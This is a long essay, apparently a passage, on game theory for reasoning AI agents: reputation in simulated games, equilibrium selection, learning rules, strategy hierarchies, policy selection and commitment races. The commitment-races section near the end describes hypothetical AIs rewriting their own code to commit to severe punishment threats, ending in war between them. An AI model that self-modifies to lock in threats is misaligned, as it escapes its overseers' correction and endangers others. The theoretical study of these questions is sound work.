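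The stubborn driver is an exception because Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's theorem covers only reputations for behaviour that is not part of an equilibrium of the single round. If Column swerves, going straight is Row's best response, so she has no reason to swerve herself.

According to Wolitzky, when Row is much more patient than a long-lived Column, noisy signals can also help her by restoring the commitment payoff she does not get in Schmidt's example. Column sees how Row responds to accidental departures from the usual pattern, so it learns her whole strategy and no longer has to fear a hidden punishment.

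### Types fixed in source code

In recursive joint simulation, a player's program can serve as her type. Suppose a random draw gives Row a stubborn program with probability 1% and an ordinary one otherwise, and Column does not see which. The device runs copies of the program Row has, so her type is the same at every level of simulation.

By the equivalence theorem, each of the two programs gives the same expected payoffs against any strategy of Column's in the game with the device as in a repeated game. Weighting the two cases by 1% and 99% keeps the payoffs equal, so the equilibria should match too. This is an inference, because Kovarik and colleagues state their theorem for players without private types, and none of the reputation papers cited here contains a proof for simulated rounds.

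If the inference is right, each reputation result carries over with its conditions. All the copies of both players care about the real outcome and face the same p, so the players are equally patient. This means the 1989 theorem does not apply, but Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer's does. In Chicken, an ordinary Row should get nearly 3 if p is high enough and only her type is in doubt. In games where both players want the same outcome, her reputation may not help her.

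Row could more easily exploit a myopic Column, whose copies each care only about the payoff at their own level. These copies behave like a series of short-lived opponents, and with a 1% refusal rate Row is guaranteed an average payoff of 2.74. The crashes that build her reputation don't lower her payoff if they happen in a simulation. There are at most two crashes, and the chance that either happens at the real level is at most 1.99%. The myopic agents built on logical inductors seem exploitable in the same way.

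The 1982 result does not apply to a device that always runs the same number of simulations, because only the last round earns anything, and ordinary players defect in that round. It might apply if the number of simulations is uncertain but has a known upper limit, because the real round could come well before the limit. But the original proof weights payoffs from all rounds equally, so it would need reworking for that case.

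### Types in an unfinished computation

It is less clear what a type would be for an agent whose rounds are stages of one deliberation. The nearest thing to a stubborn type is a program that returns "straight" at every stage. An ordinary Row could imitate it by keeping "straight" as her provisional decision. In Chicken she could do so through the last stage, because going straight is her best move once Column has decided to swerve. In the Dilemma, an ordinary Row who has imitated tit-for-tat does better by defecting at the last stage, which is the only stage that determines the payoffs.

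Imitation also requires Column to be unsure what kind of player Row is, and an agent that can read Row's source code may see that she is ordinary. Kreps and colleagues found that both players may cooperate until near the end even if Column knows that Row is not the tit-for-tat player, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Cooperation unravels completely once Row's type is common knowledge. Two agents that openly exchange source code have common knowledge of the code, though not of everything that follows from it.

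Uncertainty about what a known program will do could therefore replace uncertainty about types. For instance, Column might not have finished analysing Row's program and might give a 1% probability to the program going straight at every stage. This comparison is an inference too, and it has two weaknesses. First, only Row's moves reveal her type in the standard model, whereas here Column may learn what her program will do just by thinking longer. If Column proves that the program swerves at the last stage, seeing it go straight at earlier stages cannot restore Column's doubt. Second, the sixfold rise after each surprise comes from Bayes' rule, which a logical inductor's early beliefs may not follow.

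Column's forecasts are summaries, which makes them more like noisy signals than exact observations, so a reputation for cooperative behaviour may fade. A reputation for stubbornness in Chicken should last longer. It also doesn't require a common clock, because a stubborn program makes the same decision at every stage, however Column numbers the stages.

Reputation may fail for a simpler reason if Column can stop thinking and act before Row has established a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyses games that a player can end permanently by making a certain kind of move. Without strong assumptions about how the game can end, almost any outcome is possible again, as in the folk theorem. Column's decision to stop deliberating resembles such an exit, although the earlier rounds in that model have payoffs, unlike stages of reasoning.

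### The hitchhiker's second chance

The traveller in the desert has the opposite problem: he has to lose a reputation. The commenter dranorter wrote under Demski's post that the term "logical time" appealed partly because of this case. Paul Ekman has noticed that the traveller is lying about paying, and the traveller wants another chance. Just repeating his promise won't help, even if Ekman misses the lie this time, because the traveller is still the person who had to lie a moment ago.

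If types never change, the traveller can't convince Ekman that he is committed to paying. A type committed to paying would not have lied, so Ekman now assigns that type probability zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The traveller therefore needs Ekman to believe that a traveller's type can change.

Wolitzky summarises a similar model from reputation theory, by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, in which the long-lived player's type has a small fixed chance of being redrawn each round. Even rare changes restore lasting reputations under imperfect monitoring, because opponents can never be certain that the player is still ordinary.

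For the traveller, however, the possibility of change cuts both ways. Suppose there is a probability r that thinking about the failed lie has turned him into someone who pays, and the same probability that thinking during the ride will turn him back. If he can't become a payer during the ride, he will pay with probability

r × (1 − r)

This is never more than 1/4. So Ekman has to believe that a change was likely before the ride and is unlikely during it.

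In dranorter's account, the traveller can show that he will pay by placing himself after two events in logical time. In the first, an earlier version of him got a ride from an earlier Ekman and didn't pay. In the second, Ekman had learned from this and refused a ride to a later version of the traveller, who hadn't expected Ekman to learn and died in the desert. The present traveller has to show that he has learned from both cases, and that he has already considered what he will think in the car, when the town is close and paying no longer benefits him, and still means to pay.

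## Which equilibrium the agents reach

Treating a single game as a repeated one usually leaves the outcome open. Cooperation becomes possible, but by the folk theorem so does almost any other outcome. Demski acknowledged in his 2018 post that the theorem makes it hard to avoid very bad outcomes, such as near-constant defection, even when much better equilibria are available. In Chicken, though, a reputation for stubbornness can decide who gives way when only one driver might be stubborn.

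### Cooperation at a price

Some of these equilibria are mostly cooperative but unfair. Kovarik and colleagues mention one for recursive joint simulation in which Row cooperates and Column defects whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten. In all other rounds both cooperate. Column uses grim trigger to make Row accept this schedule, so any departure from it leads to permanent mutual defection.

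The payoffs used so far show that Row would put up with this. Suppose the device refuses 1% of the time. Row has to give way after watching 0, 10, 20 and so on simulations, and the probability that the real players watch one of these numbers is

(1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) = 0.01 / 0.0956 ≈ 10.5%

Row therefore averages 2.69 and Column 3.21. If Row defects when it is her turn to give way, both players defect from that level up and she gets 1. If she gives way, she can still expect 2.69, because the round is probably a simulation. At the other levels, she would get 1.04 by defecting, as calculated earlier, and at least 2.69 by keeping to the schedule. The schedule favours Column, who has even less reason to depart from it, so this is an equilibrium.

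Column could also demand more.

| Row gives way when the number of simulations is | Row's average | Column's average | Equilibrium at p = 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Divisible by 10 | 2.69 | 3.21 | Yes |
| Divisible by 5 | 2.39 | 3.41 | Yes |
| Even | 1.49 | 4.01 | Yes |
| Any number | 0 | 5 | No, because Row gets 1 by defecting |

The same threats support the reverse schedules, in which Column gives way.

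Agents that forecast each other separately may be unable to enforce such schedules, because they have no shared count of rounds. Lagunoff and Matsui (1995), in *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games*, found that in some games the large number of equilibria arises from the assumption that players always move simultaneously. Their result covers pure coordination games, where the players have identical payoffs. If the players revise their moves at different times, a patient player can switch to the better move and expect the other to follow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken the players' interests conflict, so the lack of a shared count of rounds doesn't remove the multiplicity of equilibria.

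### From Prisoner's Dilemma to stag hunt

In a stag hunt, one hunter can catch a hare, but a stag takes two. Catching the stag together is best for both of them. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, so the best response to a partner who hunts hare is to hunt hare too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

Demski says in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. The table shows why. It gives the average payoffs at p = 0.9 for players who choose between two plans for the whole repeated game.

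| | Column follows grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row follows grim trigger | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| Row always defects | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Grim trigger takes the place of the stag. Row does better by following it if she thinks Column will do so with a probability above

(1 − p) / (3p − 1)

This is 1/17 at p = 0.9 and about 0.5% at p = 0.99. If these were the only two plans, cooperating would require very little trust.

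There are many more plans, and agents that follow different ones can do badly. Suppose that Row follows grim trigger while Column follows the schedule that favours Column in every tenth round, again with a 1% refusal rate. Column defects at the lowest level, as its schedule allows. Row takes this as a betrayal and defects at the next level, which Column also takes as a betrayal. From then on both defect, and each averages about 1.03. If they had agreed on either plan, each would have averaged at least 2.69.

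Demski later revised the comparison along these lines. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* takes its last term from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people pick the same option without communicating. An earlier version of the title referred to Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend time together but prefer different activities. That game seems closer to the position of Row and Column, who both want to cooperate but disagree about the terms.

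### Choosing behind separate veils

An updateless driver in Chicken can make an adaptable one swerve, but two updateless agents have no such advantage over each other. Demski compares their situation to writing decisions on slips of paper at the same moment, without seeing each other's. Agents that are not updateless may also have to move simultaneously, but they can use experience to guess each other's moves.

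Demski therefore argues that selecting an equilibrium requires learning, whether from real or imagined rounds. In his view, even a proof-based program like FairBot, which works in stages, runs a simple learning algorithm. An agent that refuses to update cannot learn this way. However, the learning can be purely logical, and he still thinks it wise to be updateless about ordinary empirical facts.

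He draws a parallel with the veil of ignorance, a device moral philosophers use to find fair rules by imagining that people choose them without knowing their own position in society. An updateless agent similarly chooses its policy without using what it knows about its situation. Its copies make the same choice because they share a prior, the probabilities they start from before learning anything. Two separately built agents have no reason to share a prior. People's beliefs are similar largely because they have all learned a lot from long experience of the same world, and agents behind a veil set aside exactly this kind of knowledge.

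For example, Row's prior might imply that most agents insist on equal treatment, while Column's might imply that most give way in every tenth round. Each then chooses the policy that looks best from behind its own veil, and each gets 1.03. Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium doesn't apply here, since it also assumes a common prior.

The argument is weaker for two copies of one program, or for agents whose designers agreed on a convention in advance. For other agents, Demski suggests learning to be updateless. They would construct their veils carefully from experience to make them more likely to match, but he says it is unclear whether this would help them coordinate.

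### Does game theory need to pick an equilibrium?

Some of Demski's readers doubted there was a problem to solve. The commenter cousin_it wrote that multiplayer games have no best player, because how well a player does depends on who else exists. The same is true of theories for choosing the best player. Another commenter supported this by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. Among programs that reason by proof, any strategy also has some opponent that tries to defect against it specifically.

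Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone, but said he wasn't asking for one. No strategy is best in every environment either, yet decision theory still defines which strategy is best given an agent's uncertainty about its environment. He wanted a similar account for games, in which agents reason about other agents the same way they reason about anything else. Nash equilibrium doesn't provide one, since it assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, which is doubtful when there are several.

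Another reply was that game theory doesn't need to say how players reason. Side-blotched lizards have three mating variants, each with an advantage over one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Game theory describes their situation even though the lizards don't reason about it. When players do reason, game theory still shows which situations no player can escape alone, whatever decision theory she uses.

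This fairly describes what equilibrium concepts do, but two agents can't learn from it what to expect of each other. The lizards reached their present balance through many generations of selection, which resembles learning, so the example seems compatible with Demski's claim that something has to provide the experience.

### Letting players decline

Kovarik and colleagues expect that players would normally use joint simulation only if it helped all of them. By default, they play the ordinary game. Joint simulation requires each player to delegate the decision to an agent that can be simulated, which is unlikely to happen without the player's consent. If the default outcome is some equilibrium of the ordinary game, players should agree to joint simulation only when they expect an outcome that they all prefer to that equilibrium.

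In the Dilemma this rules out very little, because the default gives each player 1 and the folk theorem already covers only outcomes that give each player more than 1. Even the harshest equilibrium schedule in the table gives Row an average of 1.49, which is better for her than going without the device.

Consent matters more in Chicken, but its effect depends on what the drivers would do without an agreement. If they would randomise separately, each expects 5/6 and can reject any device that gives them less. Taking turns to go straight gives them a total of 3 to divide, so Row could get anything from 5/6 to 13/6. If everyone already expects Row to swerve, Column gets 3 without the device, which is the most it can get from any outcome, so it has no reason to agree.

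The players must also predict which equilibrium they will reach with the device before they consent to it, so part of the selection problem remains. The argument does not extend easily to Demski's agents either, because it relies on a player being able to refuse to hand over its source code, and an agent that others can already predict has no such option.

### Evolutionary stability

In a reply to a comment on his 2018 post, Demski suggested evolutionary stability as a possible analogy for reasoning agents. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Selection involves no reasoning about reasoning, so it avoids an endless regress. The idea also accounts for how a solution affects later learning, which Demski considered necessary.

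In the stag-hunt table with p = 0.9, a rare grim-trigger player among constant defectors averages 0.9 while the defectors average about 1, so grim trigger can't spread. A rare defector among grim-trigger players averages 1.4 while the grim-trigger players average about 3, so defection can't spread either. But grim-trigger players do better than defectors whenever they make up more than 1/17 of the population, so defectors would have to exceed 16/17 to displace them. If chance occasionally produces large groups of newcomers, the population should spend most of its time cooperating.

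That advantage is less secure if other strategies can appear. An unconditional cooperator scores exactly as well among grim-trigger players as the grim-trigger players do, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Once they exceed 4/9 of the population, a constant defector averages more than 3 and defection can spread. Hutter's copying agents lost their cooperation in much the same way.

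Evolution also does little to remove unfair schedules. In a population that expects the agent playing Row to give way in every tenth round, a lone agent who insists on equal treatment as Row gets a payoff of 1.03 instead of 2.69.

### Settling when things go well

The selectors discussed so far leave several cooperative outcomes possible. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) describes a learning rule that selects the outcome with the highest total payoff. Such an outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Demski's *Pavlov Generalizes* presents the rule as an extension of Pavlov, because an agent following it repeats its move when things go well and otherwise tries something else.

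Each agent remembers a benchmark, consisting of a move and the payoff it brought, and is either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The rule has an experimentation rate ε and a constant c larger than the number of agents.

- A content agent repeats its benchmark move, except that with probability εᶜ it tries another.
- A discontent agent picks a move at random.
- A content agent that sees the same move and payoff as its benchmark stays content.
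- In all other cases the agent takes its latest move and payoff u as its new benchmark. It is then content with probability ε¹⁻ᵘ and discontent otherwise.

The agents don't need to know the rules of the game, or even that other agents exist. If only some are content, the rest keep moving at random, which changes the payoffs and soon makes everyone discontent. Lasting calm therefore requires all the agents to become content at once. With n agents, multiplying their individual chances gives

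ε^(n − total payoff)

Agents are most likely to settle into a calm state at the outcome with the highest total payoff. They leave a calm state only after an experiment, which is about equally unlikely in every calm state. Marden and colleagues prove that, as ε approaches 0, agents spend almost all their time at outcomes with the highest total payoff, even if these are not equilibria of the single-round game.

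To apply the rule to the Dilemma table, divide every payoff by 6.

| Outcome | Total payoff | Chance that both accept it | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | ε | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Only Row defects, or only Column | 5/6 | ε^(7/6) | 0.0046 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Both defect | 1/3 | ε^(5/3) | 0.0005 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

At ε = 0.01, the two lopsided outcomes together are almost as likely as mutual cooperation, so both agents cooperate only about half the time. At ε = 0.000001, they both cooperate about 83% of the time. But each calm spell then lasts around 500 billion rounds, even with c as low as 2, and about one spell in six is lopsided.

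The rule was also slow when Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025) tested it in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* with ten agents that had two moves each. Even with the best choice of ε, the agents spent a negligible share of 10 billion steps at the optimum, and their total payoff was on average about 11% below it. Kiremitci and colleagues propose a faster method that requires communication. For a fixed number of rounds, the agents move at random, and each broadcasts a single bit that is more likely to be 1 when its payoff is high. Each agent counts how often it made each move in rounds when everyone broadcast 1, then commits to the move with the highest count. The method has a guarantee for a finite number of rounds if a single outcome is best and ε is small enough. It also relies on agents broadcasting honestly, since an agent that sent 1 only after its favourite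 outcomes would shift the choice towards them.

The original rule can also fail if one group of agents affects another but not the reverse. Marden and colleagues give a two-player example in which Row's payoff doesn't depend on Column, and the pair may settle on an outcome that is good for Row but has a lower total payoff. This matters for agents that predict each other, because one of them may ignore the other's reasoning. Random disturbances are less of a problem, as *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the result to games that have them. Which outcome has the highest total also depends on how one scales the payoffs, since doubling one player's payoffs would give that player's interests more weight.

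### How a bully exploits the rule

Self-interested agents may have no reason to follow the rule. Demski points out that a bully can make an agent content with little by making better payoffs look impossible. In an example that is not Demski's, Column does this to a Row who follows the rule by defecting after she cooperates and switching its own move after she defects. If Row keeps defecting, her payoff changes every round, so she soon becomes discontent again. She can settle only into the outcome where she cooperates and Column defects.

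At ε = 0.01 and c = 2, this takes Column a few hundred rounds, and Row then gives in for about 10,000 rounds. With ε at one in a million, Column would have to wait for millions of rounds. Demski describes this as a trade-off between speed and exploitability. An agent with a high ε settles quickly, so a bully can exploit it by offering only bad deals. With a moderate ε, the bully has to be very patient. With a very low ε, the agent almost never settles, so others have no incentive to offer it anything good and respond as well as they can to its random moves. Demski would choose a moderate rate and accept that the agents may settle on a worse outcome.

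If an agent knew in advance what payoff was fair, it could settle as soon as it received that much. The fair payoff is easy to work out in a symmetric game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in general it requires a theory of fairness. Demski also considers a version for agents that forecast instead of playing real rounds. Such an agent would do what it predicts itself doing if it expects a good result, and otherwise try to make the prediction false. He says it isn't obvious that this would work well.

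### Ranking predictions by preference

Two programs that each predict the other will cooperate may both cooperate, and the same programs may both defect if they predict defection, so either prediction can be self-fulfilling. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* proposes choosing between such predictions explicitly. A prediction module receives the other player's program, the input to that program, and a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. It returns a proof that the program will produce a particular output from the list, choosing the highest-ranked one it can prove in the available computing time. If it finds no proof, it reports an error and the player can use a safe default.

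Preferences are included because accurate prediction alone doesn't determine the outcome. RaifBot, for instance, defects against itself because it looks for a proof of defection. A module that looks for cooperation first avoids this. In a stag hunt, both players rank the stag first, so the method should work well.

It helps less when the players rank the outcomes differently. Suppose each driver in Chicken goes straight if it can prove that the other will swerve, and otherwise swerves. By the stage rule for proof-based programs, both go straight at stage 1. That makes "the other driver swerves" false, so both swerve from stage 2 on. They avoid a crash, but each gets 1, while a shared coin toss to decide who swerves would have given each an average of 1.5.

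A shared predictor could instead rank the outcomes for everyone. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome. Diffractor (2021), in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, objects that this treats an agent as a strategy with preferences attached, although the mathematics does not require the strategy to further those preferences. The oracle might then make compromises to satisfy preferences that have no effect on what the agent does.

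### Strategies that respond to strategies

Diffractor also describes a hierarchy of strategies, based on how much of the other player's reasoning each one takes into account.

| Level | What the strategy takes into account | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A move | Go straight |
| 1 | The other's move | A move | Swerve if the other goes straight |
| 2 | The other's level-1 strategy | A move | Go straight if the other would then swerve |
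| 3 | The other's level-2 strategy | A level-1 strategy | Copy the other's move, so that cooperating pays |
| 4 | The other's level-3 strategy | A level-2 strategy | Ignore threats, so that making them doesn't pay |

A strategy at level n, for n of 2 or more, takes the other player's level n−1 strategy as input and returns the player's own level n−2 strategy. If the players are one level apart, this determines their moves. Suppose Row is at level 3 and Column at level 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row sees that Column will choose the best move against whatever reaction she adopts, so she chooses to copy Column's move. Column sees this and cooperates, so Row does too.

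However, Row could get more than 3 by cooperating with probability 0.34 if Column is certain to cooperate, and always defecting otherwise. Column then gets 1.02 by cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else, so it cooperates and Row gets 4.32. Being one level higher lets Row choose the equilibrium, and if she is self-interested, she has no reason to choose a fair one. In Diffractor's Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, which adds a move that is disastrous for both players, she can even threaten to use that move unless Column cooperates while she defects. A level-4 opponent refuses to give in to such threats so that Row has no reason to make them, and Diffractor notes that people reason this way quite naturally.

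When the players are at the same level, the hierarchy no longer determines the outcome. At level 1, each player's move depends on the other's. If the players can randomise, and their reactions change smoothly enough, at least one pair of strategies is consistent with both reactions. But there may be several such pairs, as in Chicken, and the players may not reach any of them by repeatedly adjusting to each other.

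Each player could have a strategy at each of two neighbouring levels. Play can then unwind in two ways, depending on whose higher-level strategy is used, and the results may differ. In Chicken, if both drivers have the level-1 and level-2 strategies in the table, Row goes straight and Column swerves when Row's level-2 strategy is paired with Column's level-1 strategy. The other pairing reverses these actions. These outcomes are the two equilibria the players originally had to choose between.

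With three players, the problem can arise even if one is a level above the rest, because once that player's strategy is fixed, the other two still face a game between equals.

Vanessa Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy was designed for players at the same level. At each level, the players' strategies define a random process that moves between pairs of strategies one level down. Under certain technical conditions, the share of time the process spends at each pair approaches a unique value. The method draws a pair at random according to these shares, then does the same at the next level down until it reaches actual moves. It works for any number of players. Their moves can be correlated because the method assumes that all players see the same random draws. Diffractor says little else is known about it.

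Without such a shared procedure, each player could try to work out the other's level and go one higher, but two identical players who do this never finish.

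## When to stop deliberating and commit

Two players who each try to reason one level beyond the other never finish, so an agent has to stop at some point. Even if computing uses no resources, the stopping point still affects the outcome. Stopping here means fixing a policy for all later stages. The agent can keep calculating afterwards, but new results affect its move only as the policy allows.

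If Row stops deliberating early, Column can work out what she will do and adjust to it. In Chicken this helps her, because Column swerves once it sees that she has committed to going straight. If she stops late, she can adjust to Column instead, and her beliefs are better by then, so she is less likely to commit to something foolish.

### A game about when to commit

Suppose each driver can either commit early to going straight or wait. A driver who waits sees whether the other has committed, and swerves if so. Assume that if both wait, both swerve, like the two proof-seeking drivers in the earlier example. The payoffs are then the same as in the original Chicken table, with committing in place of going straight and waiting in place of swerving.

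| | Column waits | Column commits early |
|---|---|---|
| Row waits | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Row commits early | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver commits and the other waits. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits early with a probability q that makes the two options equally good:

3(1 − q) − 10q = 1 − q

This gives q = 1/6. As in ordinary Chicken, the drivers crash one time in 36 and average 5/6 each, less than the 1 they would each get if both waited. The drivers now have to settle who commits first instead of who goes straight.

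Giving the drivers more chances to commit lowers their expected payoffs. Suppose they can commit at any of several stages, and see after each stage whether the other has committed. Let v be the payoff each expects if neither commits at the current stage. Replacing the right-hand side of the equation with v(1 − q) gives each driver an expected payoff of 10v/(13 − v). Working backwards from v = 1 after the last stage gives these results.

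| Stages at which the drivers can commit | Chance that each commits at the first stage | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17.8% | 5.0% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 20.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 12.1% | 0.10 |

A driver who waits at one stage may lose the race at the next. This makes waiting less valuable, so each driver is more willing to risk a crash now. As the number of stages grows, the average payoff approaches 0, which a driver could get by always giving way. An agent that can commit at any step of a long calculation is in roughly this position.

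Improving the outcome for drivers who both wait reduces the pressure to commit but doesn't remove it. If they would then toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets an average of 1.5 from waiting together. With one chance to commit, each driver commits with probability 3/23, or 13%, and averages 1.30. The temptation to commit would disappear only if both drivers got 3 from waiting, which is impossible.

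### Choosing a policy early and thinking later

Demski's method of policy selection tries to combine an early choice with late information. The agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* runs a logical inductor for n steps in total, but it chooses its policy after only f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. One possible choice is f(n) = log n. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
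2. It uses these early beliefs to estimate how well each policy on a list would do, and picks the best. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at step n and returns an act.
3. It runs the inductor up to step n and gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen policy.

With logarithms to base 2, an agent that thinks for a million steps chooses its policy at about step 20. Doubling the total number of steps delays the choice by only one step.

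The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, so that it eventually corrects mistaken beliefs about policies it would otherwise never try. The list of policies also has to grow slowly, because an agent that picks the policy with the highest of many rough estimates tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. The inductor's traders need time to correct this.

Policy selection resembles UDT 2, an informal successor to UDT 1.1 in which the agent represents policies as programs and decides how long to think before choosing one. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, asked which problems policy selection gets right and UDT 2 gets wrong. Demski knew of none, but said that he could define policy selection precisely and that f determines how updateless the agent is. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that the fixed deadline still leaves some flexibility, because the agent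 can choose the policy of thinking longer before it really decides.

The method succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor if the agent chooses its policy before it knows the prediction, so f(n) has to be small compared with the number of steps the predictor runs. If the agent runs for a million steps and the predictor for a thousand, choosing at step 20 is probably early enough. If the predictor runs for only ten steps, the agent may already know the prediction by step 20, and f would have to grow more slowly. The agent can also exploit a predictor that fills the closed box whenever it assigns at least a 95% probability to one-boxing. By taking both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time, the agent gains almost $50 on average.

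Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin is a similar case. A reliable predictor asks the agent for $100 if a particular digit of π is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, provided it expects that the agent would have paid in the odd case. Before the agent knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, paying only loses it $100. Policy selection leads the agent to pay as long as the inductor can't work out the digit within f(n) steps.

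Some problems require an agent to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Choosing that early may be impossible if the agent receives sensory data, or axioms about itself, from the start.

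### Why the theory does not fix f

A slower-growing f handles weaker predictors and easier digits, but the agent then chooses with worse beliefs. If the inductor needs 50 steps to form sensible beliefs about the policies, an agent with f(n) = log₂ n has to run for about 10¹⁵ steps before it chooses sensibly. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent that pays even when the digit is easy to compute has to take seriously some possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

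His results concern what the agent does eventually, as n grows, so they don't show where to set f for a particular n. Ideally, the agent's early beliefs would already allow for everything it might later compute, or at least reflect how unreliable they are, but nobody has found a way to guarantee this. The agent also can't change its policy after choosing it. The policy may be clever enough to imitate a better one that the agent discovers later, but this isn't guaranteed.

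Slowing f doesn't always help either. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to 0, and it stops crossing. As long as f keeps growing, the agent eventually finds this proof before it chooses a policy. Demski had only sketched the argument, and Christiano was not convinced by it.

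Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the start and commit to a response as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to detect them.

Richard Ngo proposed adding an intermediate level. The agent would use its beliefs at step f(f(n)) to decide how to use its beliefs at step f(n), and would use those to decide how to use its beliefs at step n. For an agent that runs for a million steps, this puts the first choice at about step 4. Martín Soto, who had tried extra levels in his own research, answered that they can help in particular cases. They add protection against information that the agent would be better off ignoring, but they also make the earliest decisions sillier. How fast f should grow is still an open question.

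Soto thought the problem had no general solution. An agent can update too little and be left with its chaotic early beliefs, or update so much that it learns things it should have ignored. To avoid both, it would have to know in advance which information to use. It could learn this only by thinking for a long time, which is itself updating. Otherwise, it would have to be lucky in its starting beliefs.

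Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent that updates too little might hand control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much might miss opportunities to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. Soto agreed that researchers should study human starting beliefs and the actual environment instead of looking for a rule that works everywhere.

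### Commitment races

The pressure to choose early is more dangerous when other agents are under it too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. These agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other. "First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other rather than to clock time, because at each point in its thinking an agent yields to the commitments it has learned about so far.

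Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so these agents have a reason to become updateless as soon as possible. If two agents commit without knowing of each other's commitments, the result can be disastrous for both. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

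The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The two solutions may differ only slightly. Suppose Row and Column are dividing a dollar. Row's payoff is her share, while Column's is the square root of its share, so Column cares most about the first few cents. The Nash solution gives Row 66.7 cents, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her 61.8. If Row insists on the Nash solution and Column on the other, their claims exceed the dollar by about five cents, and each sees the other as a bully.

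Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such foolish commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have become wise enough to avoid doing so. He answers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among humans by arguing that an AI could bind itself simply by altering its code, that others would find its threats easier to believe, and that some AIs might be hard to retaliate against. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he couldn't actually commit to it.

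*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a similar race between updateless agents. Such an agent wants the option of moving first in every game. This seems harmless, because the agent can use its early move to decide to wait. But when two such agents meet, each tries to settle how it will decide before the other does. Each also wants to know how the other's behaviour depends on its own, but must examine this without updating on what it finds. Demski calls this a race to make "the most uninformed decision".

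The decision also gets harder as the time to make it gets shorter. A driver choosing between two acts has two options, but choosing one of those acts for each of ten possible observations raises the number of options to 1,024.

### Should the agent that thinks less win?

A commenter on Demski's post argued that opponents can't exploit an agent for thinking longer. Suppose a clever driver turns herself into a reckless one because she expects the agent to swerve. If the agent crashes into drivers who have done this, clever drivers have no reason to do it.

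A second commenter asked what a person should do in Chicken against the first commenter's proof-based agent if the agent could simulate the person's decisions. The person should go straight, since the agent would discover this and conclude that swerving was best. To crash instead, the agent would have to prove that the person won't swerve and then not treat this as a settled fact. Nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general. The second commenter added that thinking longer can make an agent too hard to predict, so it may miss a chance to cooperate.

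The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubts that a weaker reasoner should win just by committing first. Suppose two players are dividing $10. The first demands $6, and both get nothing if the second refuses. If the second player thinks $5 is fair, they can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so committing to the demand earlier gains them nothing.

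The same approach works in the game about when to commit. Suppose a driver who has waited finds that the other has committed, and goes straight with probability r instead of always swerving. Committing early is then worth 3(1 − r) − 10r, which falls to 1, the payoff when both wait, if r is 2/13, or about 15%. But against an opponent who really has committed, going straight this often gives the driver an average of −1.54, compared with 0 from always swerving.

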